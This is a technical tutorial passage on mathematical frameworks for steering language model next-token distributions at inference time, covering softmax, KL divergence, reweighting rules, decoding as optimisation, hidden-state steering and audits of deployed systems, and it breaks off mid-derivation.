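# Formal frameworks for steering autoregressive language model outputs at inference time

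## Next-token distributions and what it means to steer them

An autoregressive language model produces text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Steering at inference time means changing these probabilities while the model runs, without modifying the model itself. A developer might do this to keep a chatbot polite or to make sure the output is valid code. The mathematical frameworks describe which new probabilities to use at each step and how they affect the finished text.

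### Tokens and prefixes

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes a tokenizer as cutting raw text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes. Most tokens are words or parts of words. The usual way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Eight characters have become three tokens, and the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five.

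Real vocabularies are much larger. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for gpt-oss. Different tokenizers split the same sentence at different places, so a next-token probability is meaningful only for a given tokenizer. From here on, we assume the tokenizer is fixed.

The prefix is the model's full input at a given step, consisting of the user's prompt and the tokens generated so far. A special token marks the end of the text, and generation stops when the program draws it.

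### Logits and softmax

For each prefix, the model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. In the usual design, the network condenses the prefix into a vector h, the hidden state, and a last layer computes the logits as Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation.

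The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Write z(v) for the logit of token v and x for the prefix. Then

p(v | x) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The sum in the denominator is the normaliser.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, a and b, with logits 0.405 and 0. Their exponentials are about 1.5 and 1, the normaliser is their sum, 2.5, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the same constant to both logits multiplies both exponentials and the normaliser by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Because exponentials are always positive, softmax never returns zero for a finite logit, so an unsteered model leaves every token possible at every step, however unlikely.

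Many systems divide the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature below one concentrates the distribution on the more probable tokens. At τ = 0.5, the two probabilities above become 0.69 and 0.31. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches always choosing the most probable token.

### The probability of a whole text

The chain rule of probability connects single steps to complete texts. The probability of a text y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a given prompt, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all that came before:

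p(y) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The letter p thus stands for both the next-token distribution at a prefix and the distribution over finished texts. The first determines the second. Baptista and colleagues point out that drawing one token after another from the next-token distributions yields an exact sample from the distribution over texts. Generation therefore takes little computation despite the large number of possible texts.

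With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token sequences. The model can compute the probability of any one of them with ten next-token predictions, but summing over all of them, or searching through all of them for the best one, is infeasible. This asymmetry causes much of the difficulty of steering.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that when the chain rule is applied to next-token distributions that each sum to one, the probabilities of all finite texts can still sum to less than one. For example, if the end token has probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all runs never stop. In practice, a cap on length removes the problem because a text that reaches the cap counts as finished.

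### KL divergence

Any discussion of steering needs a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two next-token distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ),

with the sum again over the vocabulary. It is the average, over tokens drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable q makes the token than p does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

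If p gives token a probability 0.6 and token b 0.4, and q gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the first term of KL(q ‖ p) is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) = 0.230 and the second is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, for a total of about 0.09 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.10. The difference can be much larger. If q gives probability zero to a token that p allows, as happens with any method that forbids tokens outright, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, while KL(q ‖ p) can stay small.

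KL divergence suits autoregressive models because it follows the chain rule too. The divergence between two distributions over whole texts equals the sum, over all positions, of the average divergence between the next-token distributions at that position. Entesari and colleagues use this identity to measure how much their steering disturbs a model. They point out that the average runs over prefixes that the steered process generates, not over prefixes typical of the original model. A change at one step alters which prefixes appear later, and the sum includes those later effects.

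The identity also implies that small per-token changes add up. An average of 0.09 nats per token, as in the calculation above, comes to 9 nats over 100 tokens, so texts drawn from q are, in the geometric mean, about 8,000 times more probable under q than under p.

### Steering as a map

Call the language model with its fixed weights the base model. (Elsewhere the phrase often means a model that has had no training beyond its first stage. Here it may be a fully trained chatbot.) Steering is a map F that takes three inputs and returns a new next-token distribution:

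q(· | x) = F( p(· | x), g, x ).

The dot stands for all tokens at once. The first input is the base model's next-token distribution. The second, g, is the guidance signal, meaning any information about which outputs the user wants, such as a classifier, a reward, a second language model, or a grammar. The third is the prefix. The map F is the token rule, and its output q is the steered distribution. The program draws the next token from q, appends it to the prefix, and applies F again.

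The prefix is a separate input because the same signal can require different changes at different points in the text. For example, a grammar allows a closing bracket only where an earlier bracket is still open. As a simple example of the map, suppose the signal is that b should count double at the current step. If b has probability 0.4 and the only other token has 0.6, a token rule that doubles b's weight and rescales gives b 0.57 and the other token 0.43.

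The idea of a map from one next-token distribution to another comes from Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*. Their maps take only the base distribution as input and cover general-purpose adjustments such as temperature. The definition above adds the guidance signal g and the prefix as inputs, and their case is the one where g is empty. They also point out that applying such a map at every step produces another language model, which holds for the broader definition too. By the chain rule, q assigns a probability to every finished text, just as p does.

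*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes each decoding step as two separate operations. The decoder first chooses a distribution, then either samples a token from it or takes its most probable token. Steering concerns the first operation. If a program always takes the most probable token, q still shapes the text, but the text is not a sample from q, so statements about sampling from q do not apply to it.

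*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, sorts the ways of influencing a model at inference into prompting, changes to the model's internal representations, and decoding algorithms that alter logits or probabilities. The definition directly covers decoding algorithms that work token by token.

Changing a model's internal representations also steers its next-token distribution. Entesari and colleagues add a vector u to the hidden state just before the last layer, which changes the logits from Wh + b to W(h + u) + b and so shifts each token's logit by the corresponding entry of Wu. Adding a vector at an earlier layer also changes the next-token distribution, but no such simple formula describes the shift.

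Prompting is a borderline case of steering. Adding an instruction changes the model's input but not its weights, and the model then produces a different next-token distribution. We can describe this as steering if we take the distribution without the instruction as p and the distribution with it as part of the guidance signal.

Changes to the weights fall outside the definition. Camargo's (2026) *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a paper on auditing deployed systems, likewise separates training on human preferences, which alters the weights, from hidden instructions, retrieved documents, and changes to activations or logits, which do not. Wang and colleagues list Rank-One Model Editing among the inference-stage methods, but it is not steering under this definition because it rewrites some of the network's weights to change a stored fact.

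The definition also excludes some procedures that leave the weights unchanged, such as sampling several complete responses and keeping the one with the highest score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes these sequence-level methods from token-level methods, which modify next-token probabilities. Sequence-level methods change which finished texts are produced without applying a rule at each token. A broader definition in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) includes them because it only requires a mapping from an input, a model and extra parameters to a distribution over whole outputs, without specifying individual steps.

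### Two levels at which to state a goal

A user can state a goal for the next token or for the finished text. "Never produce this token" and "make token b twice as likely as it is now" are goals for the next token. They translate directly into a token rule because they depend only on information available at the current step.

Most goals that people care about are of the second sort. Whether a proof is correct, a summary faithful or a program free of errors depends on the complete text. The blog post *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* lists the forms such goals take: a constraint that the text must satisfy, a classifier's output for the text, or a reward that increases with its quality. In each case, the goal can be evaluated only once the text is complete, but the model has to generate the text one token at a time.

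Applying a change to the next-token distribution at every step does not, in general, produce the same change in the distribution over finished texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove this for raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them, which favours whatever was already probable. An example similar to theirs shows why. Suppose a text can open in two ways. The first opening has probability 0.45 and only one possible continuation. The second has probability 0.55, split equally between two continuations, so each of its complete texts has probability 0.275. Squaring the next-token probabilities gives 0.45² = 0.2025 for the first opening and 0.55² = 0.3025 for the second, so after rescaling the second has a probability of 60%. Squaring the probabilities of finished texts instead gives 0.2025 for the first opening and 2 × 0.275² = 0.151 for the second,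 so after rescaling the first has a probability of 57%.

Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026) find the same gap for rewards that are sums of per-token contributions in *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*. Reweighting each token by its own contribution is guaranteed to be exact only at the last position. At every earlier position, the correct rule also depends on what each candidate token leads to, which requires a sum over all continuations that is infeasible because of the size of the vocabulary. This gap between goals stated for whole texts and generation one token at a time is the main difficulty in steering, and it would remain even with a perfect classifier or reward for finished texts.

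### A two-token example

A case small enough to calculate by hand contains the whole difficulty. Every text has exactly two tokens, and each token is a or b. The base model gives the first token probability 0.6 of being a and 0.4 of being b. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9. After b, the two are equally likely, at 0.5 each. The goal is a text that ends in a. It concerns the finished text and makes no mention of the first token, which the program must nevertheless draw first. By the chain rule, the base model's probabilities for the four possible texts are:

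| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| ab | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| bb | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

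## Reweighting next-token probabilities: the general rule and its reach

Most token rules have the same form. A score s(v), computed from the guidance signal, measures how desirable each token v is at the current prefix. The rule multiplies the token's base probability by an exponential of the score and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q(v) = p(v) exp(λ s(v)) / Σ p(u) exp(λ s(u)).

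The sum runs over all tokens u, and the guidance strength λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. Both p and s depend on the prefix, which we leave out of the notation. A common shorthand is q(v) ∝ p(v) exp(λ s(v)), where ∝ means "proportional to".

Adding λ s(v) to each logit z(v) and then applying softmax gives exactly q. This is because p(v) is proportional to exp(z(v)), so p(v) exp(λ s(v)) is proportional to exp(z(v) + λ s(v)).

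Suppose b scores 1 and a scores 0 at the first step of the two-token example, where a has probability 0.6 and b has 0.4. The earlier rule that doubled b's weight is the case λ = log 2, about 0.69. At λ = 2 the probability of b is 0.83, and at λ = 5 it is 0.99. In general, the ratio q(b)/q(a) is p(b)/p(a) times exp(λ(s(b) − s(a))), so only differences between scores matter, as with logits. A score of minus infinity forbids a token.

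The formula applies whatever the purpose of the reweighting. Camargo points out that it also describes statistical watermarking, which marks generated text by slightly favouring a pseudorandom part of the vocabulary, using scores unrelated to meaning.

### The trade-off behind the exponential

Many other functions would also raise the probability of high-scoring tokens. The exponential is the solution to a particular trade-off, between a high expected score and a small departure from the base model. Suppose we look for the distribution q that maximises

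Σ q(v) s(v) − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p).

A large λ makes departures cheap, and a small λ makes them expensive. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the requirement that the probabilities add up to one by including it in the objective at a price η:

L = Σ q(v) s(v) − (1/λ) Σ q(v) log( q(v)/p(v) ) − η ( Σ q(v) − 1 ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(v) is zero:

s(v) − (1/λ) ( log( q(v)/p(v) ) + 1 ) − η = 0.

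Solving for q(v) gives

q(v) = p(v) exp(λ s(v)) × exp(−1 − λη).

The last factor is the same for every token and the probabilities must add up to one, so the factor must be one over the normaliser, which gives the general rule.

Rearranging the objective confirms that this is the only maximum. If N is the normaliser Σ p(u) exp(λ s(u)) and q* is the distribution just found, then the objective for any q equals (1/λ)(log N − KL(q ‖ q*)). The divergence is zero only when q and q* are identical, so every other q scores lower by KL(q ‖ q*)/λ.

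In the example with λ = 1, leaving the base model unchanged gives an expected score of 0.4 with no KL penalty. Always choosing b gives a score of 1 with a penalty of 0.92 nats, for a total of 0.08. The rule gives b a probability of 0.64 with a penalty of 0.12 nats, for a total of 0.52. Therefore, no other distribution with an expected score of 0.64 has as low a KL(q ‖ p). The same calculation works for distributions over finished texts, with a reward for the whole text in place of s, although the result is much harder to compute.

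### Decoding as optimisation over distributions

Ji and colleagues describe decoding methods in general as solutions to problems of this kind. Their setting is the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. With three tokens it is a triangle with a corner for each token. The decoder chooses the q that maximises

Σ q(v) s(v) − c Ω(q),

possibly with a restriction on which tokens may have positive probability. Here s(v) is the model's own score for a token, usually its logit, and no outside signal is involved. The regulariser Ω is a function that penalises some shapes of distribution more than others, and c is its weight. (Ji and colleagues call this weight λ, but it works in the opposite direction to the guidance strength. In the trade-off above, c is 1/λ.)

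At the solution, s(v) − c ∂Ω/∂q(v) has the same value for every token with positive probability. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a token with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective. Tokens with zero probability have a value no higher than this shared one.

Familiar decoders follow from this condition. With c = 0, only the highest-scoring token can have positive probability, which is greedy decoding. If Ω is negative entropy, Σ q(v) log q(v), its derivative is log q(v) + 1. The solution is then q(v) ∝ exp(s(v)/c), which is softmax at temperature c. Top-k sampling uses the same regulariser but allows only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling instead allows the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold.

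Sparsemax uses a different regulariser, half the sum of the squared probabilities. Its derivative with respect to q(v) is q(v), so the solution is q(v) = (s(v) − η)/c for tokens that score above a cut-off η and zero for the rest. No one has to choose the excluded tokens in advance. The table applies these decoders to three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The example comes from *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group.

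| Decoder | Regulariser | Allowed tokens | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None (c = 0) | All | 1, 0, 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | Negative entropy, c = 1 | All | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | Negative entropy, c = 1 | The two most probable | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | Negative entropy, c = 1 | Smallest set reaching 0.9 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |
| Sparsemax | Half the sum of squares, c = 2 | All | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

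For top-k and top-p, the framework takes the set of allowed tokens as given, so it does not justify the choice of cutoff. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, derive the cutoff by minimising the divergence from p plus a fixed penalty for each token kept. They prove that, under mild conditions, keeping the most probable tokens is optimal and a fast search finds the best number to keep.

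With KL divergence as the measure, the solution divides the kept probabilities by their sum. The objective for a set of tokens is then minus the logarithm of their total probability, plus the penalty for each token kept. In the example, keeping the second token lowers the divergence by 0.31 nats and keeping the third lowers it by another 0.04, so any penalty between those two values keeps exactly two tokens. At a prefix where the probabilities are flatter, the same penalty can keep more.

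### Combining regularisers

The optimisation view also produces new decoders. Ji and colleagues use a weighted sum of several regularisers as Ω, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The regularisers' weighted derivatives add up in the balancing condition, which then usually has no closed-form solution, so they solve it by mirror ascent. Each step computes the gradient of the objective, multiplies each probability by exp(ρ × gradient), where ρ is a step size, and rescales. The probabilities therefore stay non-negative and add up to one. Each step applies the general rule, with the current distribution as the base, the gradient as the score and ρ as the guidance strength.

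Their main example, Best-of-K, is for systems that draw K answers and then select among them or take a vote. It combines KL divergence from the base model with a reward for coverage,

Σ w(v) [ 1 − (1 − q(v))^K ],

where w(v) is a weight for each token. The bracket is the probability that token v appears at least once in K independent draws at the same prefix. With K = 16, a token with a probability of 0.01 has a 15% chance of appearing, and a token with a probability of 0.1 already has an 81% chance. Extra probability therefore brings more reward to rare tokens than to common ones. In the "diversity" version, the weights are largest for tokens whose logits lie moderately below the top one.

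The benchmark pairs four models with four sets of tasks: Qwen2.5-7B with 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), Qwen3-4B-Base with 198 science questions, LFM2.5-1.2B-Base with 541 instruction-following prompts, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT with 175 programming problems. Each decoder produces 16 answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.5 unless the experiment varies it. The main measures are pass@1, the percentage of prompts for which the first answer is correct, and pass@16, the percentage with at least one correct answer among all 16. These are the results on MATH500 with top-k sampling and k = 200:

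| Regulariser | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain top-k) | 59.8 | 90.0 |
| KL | 64.4 | 88.4 |
| Diversity | 56.0 | 91.0 |
| KL + diversity | 64.4 | 90.0 |

The combination keeps the single-answer accuracy of KL and recovers some of the variety that KL loses. But part of the gain over plain top-k can be explained by a lower temperature. Ji and colleagues show that when s is the model's own score, KL or entropy alone can only change the temperature. By their formula, the KL decoder in the table is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/3 instead of 0.5. At c = 2, the formula gives a temperature of 0.5, and the reported accuracies are identical to those of plain top-k.

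A comparison across temperatures is therefore more informative. Of the three temperatures tested, 0.25 is the best for both methods, with a pass@1 of 62.8 for plain top-k and 65.2 for the combination. Both reach 92.0 on pass@16. Scores for these decoders typically vary by under one point between random seeds, so the 2.4-point advantage in pass@1 is probably real. The same caution applies to the earlier paper, where accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0% to 71.6% at a temperature of 0.9, because lowering the temperature would probably help there too.

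Elsewhere the results are mixed. On the programming problems with top-p sampling, one combination scores 67.4 on pass@16, while each of its two parts scores 69.1 alone. The combinations are more robust when the regulariser has a large weight. On MATH500, raising c from 0.5 to 2 lowers pass@1 from 62.4 to 39.8 for diversity alone, but only from 64.2 to 57.0 when diversity is combined with KL.

The main runs use ten mirror-ascent steps per token, which leaves a small error relative to the exact solution. Generation takes 1.13 to 2.88 times as long as with the corresponding standard sampler.

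### What the rule can reach

The general rule looks like a specific recipe, but it can produce any next-token distribution that the base model permits. Take any distribution q that gives positive probability only to tokens with positive probability under p. Set

s(v) = (1/λ) log( q(v)/p(v) ),

with a score of minus infinity wherever q(v) is zero. Then p(v) exp(λ s(v)) = p(v) × q(v)/p(v) = q(v). These values already add up to one, so the normaliser is one and the rule returns exactly q. Camargo gives this proof. To move the example from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.05 and 0.95 with λ = 1, the scores are −2.48 for a and 0.87 for b.

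Softmax gives every token some probability, so the condition on q excludes nothing unless an earlier step, such as top-k, has removed tokens. Because the scores can differ from prefix to prefix, the chain rule extends the result to finished texts. For any distribution over texts that the base model can produce, some choice of scores makes token-by-token sampling reproduce that distribution exactly.

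With a suitable s, any method that outputs a next-token distribution can therefore be described as adding a score to the logits, so we learn little about a method from that description. Methods differ in what information they use to compute s, how much computation this takes, and how close s comes to the scores that the user's goal requires. The proof doesn't help us compute s in practice, because it constructs s from q, and if we already had q we could sample from it directly.

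### Steering through the hidden state

Methods that change a model's internal representations are much more limited than methods that add to the logits directly. The logits are Wh + b, where h is the last hidden state, so adding a vector u to h shifts them by Wu. W has one row for each token and d columns, where d is the length of h, so Wu always lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that W has 100,352 rows and 4,096 columns in the open model Olmo 3 8B. Adding a vector to that model's last hidden state can therefore set at most 4,096 differences between token logits independently, compared with more than 100,000 for a general logit addition.

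Adding a vector to the hidden state cannot produce every next-token distribution that the general rule can. Suppose there are three tokens, all equally probable initially, and the hidden state is a single number, with W = (1, 0, −1). Adding u to the hidden state raises the first logit by u, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third by u. The second token's probability is then 1/(1 + exp(u) + exp(−u)), which is at most 1/3 for any u. No choice of u can therefore give the second token a probability of 0.8, although the general rule can easily do so.

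Changes at earlier layers are subject to the same limit because their effects also pass through W. Finlayson and colleagues measure this limit by counting the orders in which a model can rank its tokens by probability. For a random matrix with seven rows and three columns, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders can occur, and the share shrinks rapidly as the vocabulary grows. The limit matters less for promoting a single token. In high dimensions, almost any token can be the most probable for some hidden state, but the steerer cannot then choose the rest of the distribution freely.

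Hidden-state steering is confined to a subspace, so it allows fewer shifts than logit additions, but it can reach internal states that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector to a model's internal state leads to such a state with probability one.

Steering can also have side effects. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding the usual steering vector pushed much of the probability onto the unrelated word "to" along the way. This can happen because the vector shifts the logit of every token whose row of W has a nonzero dot product with it.

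Their remedy, dual steering, makes the change in different coordinates, the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, and then finds the matching hidden state. Among all hidden states that a linear classifier scores equally for the concept, it selects the one with the smallest KL(p ‖ q). In the Gemma example, the probability moved directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

### Keeping hidden-state steering small

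Entesari and colleagues observe that hidden-state steering generally cannot reach the ideal distribution for a given reward. Their method, MISVO, instead searches for vectors that get a high reward without moving the model far. It uses a separate vector for each position in the text and optimises all of them again for every prompt.

The obvious way to keep a vector's effect small is to penalise its length, but vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the probabilities. Entesari and colleagues penalise the effect itself. For small u, they show that

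KL(q ‖ p) ≈ ½ × the variance of the logit shift Wu,

with the variance taken over tokens drawn from p. A vector that raises all logits equally has no variance and costs nothing, as it should, since softmax ignores such a shift.

The algorithm draws a batch of responses, scores them, and moves each position's vector to make the tokens of above-average responses more probable, subtracting a correction for the penalty. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best response from any round. The smaller models used 16 rounds of 16 responses, or 256 in all, and the larger ones used 32 rounds of 32.

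The comparison methods used the same number of responses as MISVO. Best-of-N draws them all from the unsteered model and keeps the best. AISP, an earlier method, also searches for vectors to add to the last hidden state. On 500 prompts from a data set of human preferences, MISVO had the highest average reward for three of four models, with 9.29 against 8.70 for Best-of-N on the smallest. AISP won on Llama-3-8B, with 11.07 against 10.80. On 120 programming problems, MISVO passed the largest share of unit tests on two of three models, beating Best-of-N by up to 3.6 percentage points, and tied with Best-of-N on the third at 73.3%.

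A separate measurement on 100 prompts, with the model LFM2.5-1.2B, shows how far each method moved the next-token distributions:

| Method | Reward | Length of u | KL from base model, in nats per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best of 256 | 8.89 | – | – |
| Penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The vectors found without a penalty are only 1.4 times as long as MISVO's but cause 3.4 times the divergence, which supports measuring a vector's effect rather than its length. The reward differences are weaker evidence, because rewards vary by about three points between prompts and the same reward model both guided the search and scored the result.

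"Minimally invasive" is also relative. Responses had at most 512 tokens, so 47.5 nats averages at least 0.09 nats per token, about as large as the change from 0.6 to 0.8 in the previous section. Entesari and colleagues measured this total on prefixes from the unsteered model, so it leaves out how steering changes which prefixes appear. On this model, MISVO took about twice as long per prompt as Best-of-N and needed nearly three times the memory.

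### Telling steering from weights

The reachability proof limits what anyone can learn about a deployed system from its outputs alone. Camargo considers two systems. One runs a base model p and adds scores that turn p into q. The other runs a different model whose weights produce q directly, without steering. Both generate texts with exactly the same probabilities, so collecting more samples gives a better estimate of q but can never show which system produced them.

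A chatbot that keeps recommending one company's products, for example, may have learned to do so in training, or its operator may be raising the logits of the company's name. Camargo's conceptual argument shows that such hidden steering is feasible but presents no evidence that any provider does it.

More access can resolve this ambiguity. An auditor who has the weights of the model that the provider claims to run can compare the served outputs with the model's own. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames this as a statistical test of whether the two distributions are the same. In practice they rarely match exactly, because even honest providers choose their own temperatures, cut-offs and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them.

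*API-TAIL* (2026) works around this using only the returned text. It measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for such settings, and counts the responses that remain improbable. With 200 requests, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 apparently honest services. When another model answered a tenth of the requests, it detected the substitution with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test cases. It detected nothing in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

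The audit tests for substituted models, though, and steering is harder to detect. A rule that shifts every response slightly could be mistaken for an honest provider's settings. Even a clear difference from the reference model doesn't identify the cause, which Camargo notes could be a different version of the weights, a hidden prompt, retrieved documents or an addition to the logits.

Access to token probabilities also helps because the output layer can produce only some logit vectors. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, show that about d full outputs are enough to map the subspace that contains all of a model's logits. They used this to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a hidden size of about 4,096. Scores that vary from prefix to prefix will generally push the logits out of the subspace, which an auditor who has mapped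 it could notice. Steering through the hidden state would keep the logits inside the subspace, so this test would not detect it. Scores that are the same at every prefix could also escape notice, because they have the same form as the constant vector b.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a finer test. A model's outputs lie on an ellipse, and changing the outputs or the weights disturbs this pattern. But checking for the ellipse requires log-probabilities, and when the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer them, for a handful of models. The token rankings that Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues study reveal less about the model but are also sensitive to changes. In their tests on a small model, a single training step left it unable to produce its old full rankings.

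The most direct remedy is for the provider to disclose what it runs in a form others can check. Camargo proposes that secure hardware sign a record of the weights, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the serving code. An auditor could then confirm that the declared policy was the one in use. People would still have to judge whether that policy is fair or lawful.

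## From a goal for the whole text to a rule for each token

With the right scores, the general rule can produce any distribution over finished texts that the base model permits. A goal for the finished text determines those scores. Deriving their formula takes little more than the chain rule of probability, but computing their values for a real model is much harder.

### The target distribution

Suppose each finished text y has a text weight φ(y), a non-negative number that expresses how strongly the user wants it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the distribution to aim for, the target, as

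σ(y) = p(y) φ(y) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) φ(y).

A text with weight zero never occurs under the target, and two texts with equal weights keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. The normaliser Z is a sum over all finished texts, equal to the average weight of the base model's outputs. Doubling every weight also doubles Z, so the target stays the same. Z depends on the prompt, and for texts of realistic length the sum has too many terms to compute.

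In the two-token example, the goal is a text that ends in a, so the weight is 1 for aa and ba and 0 for ab and bb. Z is therefore 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26. Under the target, aa has probability 0.06/0.26 = 0.231 and ba has probability 0.20/0.26 = 0.769.

### Three goals with the same form

The simplest goal is a condition that a text y either meets (φ(y) = 1) or fails (φ(y) = 0). Z is then the probability that an unsteered text meets the condition, and σ is the base model's distribution conditional on meeting it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Conditioning gives texts with curses probability zero and multiplies the probability of every other text by 1/Z, so the restriction does not make the remaining texts less fluent.

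Evidence about a text is often uncertain, as when a classifier returns only a probability that the text is polite. If φ(y) is that probability, the definition of σ is Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, φ as the likelihood, σ as the posterior, and Z as the overall probability of the observation "polite". Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 to texts that end in a and 0.2 to the others. Then Z = 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.382, and the probability of ending in a rises from 26% under the base model to 61% under σ. A condition is the special case in which φ is always 0 or 1.

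A third kind of goal is to maximise a reward r(y) without moving far from the base model. We look for the distribution q over finished texts that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q ‖ p),

where β is the price of departing from the base model, the inverse of the guidance strength λ. With φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), the earlier argument for the exponential rule carries over from tokens to texts. The objective equals β log Z − β KL(q ‖ σ), so it is largest when q = σ.

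Korbak and colleagues linked this third goal to Bayesian updating for language models. Maximising reward minus a KL penalty is a standard way to fine-tune on human preferences, and they showed that the optimal solution is a posterior with the original model as the prior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof and notes that the result was already known in work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

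A reward is not a probability, so to interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior, we need to define an observation to condition on. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* uses a hypothetical judge who accepts a text y with probability φ(y)/M, where M is the largest weight of any text. The target is the distribution of texts given that the judge accepts them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the same reading to explain the penalty, since a strong penalty means a modest update of the prior. Suppose a text earns a reward of 1 if it ends in *a* and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, texts ending in *a* have a total probability of 0.49 under the target. At β = 0.25 they have 0.95, and as β approaches zero the target approaches the prior conditional on ending in *a*.

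If one text has a higher reward than all others, removing the penalty puts all the probability on that text. Korbak and colleagues argue that this collapse is undesirable even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a useful language model has to produce varied text.

They also conclude from the Bayesian view that, in practice, the choice of target should be kept separate from the method of sampling it. Fine-tuning searches for new weights whose distribution is close to σ, while decoding-time methods keep the weights and change how the program generates text. Both can fail because φ does not express what the user wants, or because the method does not approximate σ well. A better sampler fixes only the second problem. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that β offers some protection against the first. A larger β keeps the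 target near the base model, which limits how much an inaccurate reward can distort the output.

### Summing over completions

To draw from σ one token at a time, a program needs the probability of each next token under σ. Let x be the current prefix and xv the same prefix with token v added. Write p(x) for the probability that a text from the base model begins with the tokens generated so far. The target's probability of beginning with them is the sum of σ(y) over all texts y that continue x:

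σ(x) = Σ p(y) φ(y) / Z = p(x) × Σ p(y | x) φ(y) / Z.

The second step takes out the factor p(x), which all these texts share. The remaining sum is the average text weight of the base model's completions of x. We call it the prefix value and write it V(x), so σ(x) = p(x)V(x)/Z. The probability of the next token is the ratio of σ(xv) to σ(x):

q(v | x) = σ(xv) / σ(x) = p(v | x) V(xv) / V(x).

This is the exact token rule, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states in the equivalent form q(v | x) ∝ p(v | x) V(xv). The rule multiplies each token's base probability by V(xv), the average weight of the base model's completions of xv. In the general rule, the added score λ s(v) is log V(xv). If no completion of xv has positive weight, V(xv) is zero and the score is minus infinity.

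The prefix value also satisfies a recursion. Averaging over all completions of x is the same as averaging over the next token first and over the rest of the text afterwards, so
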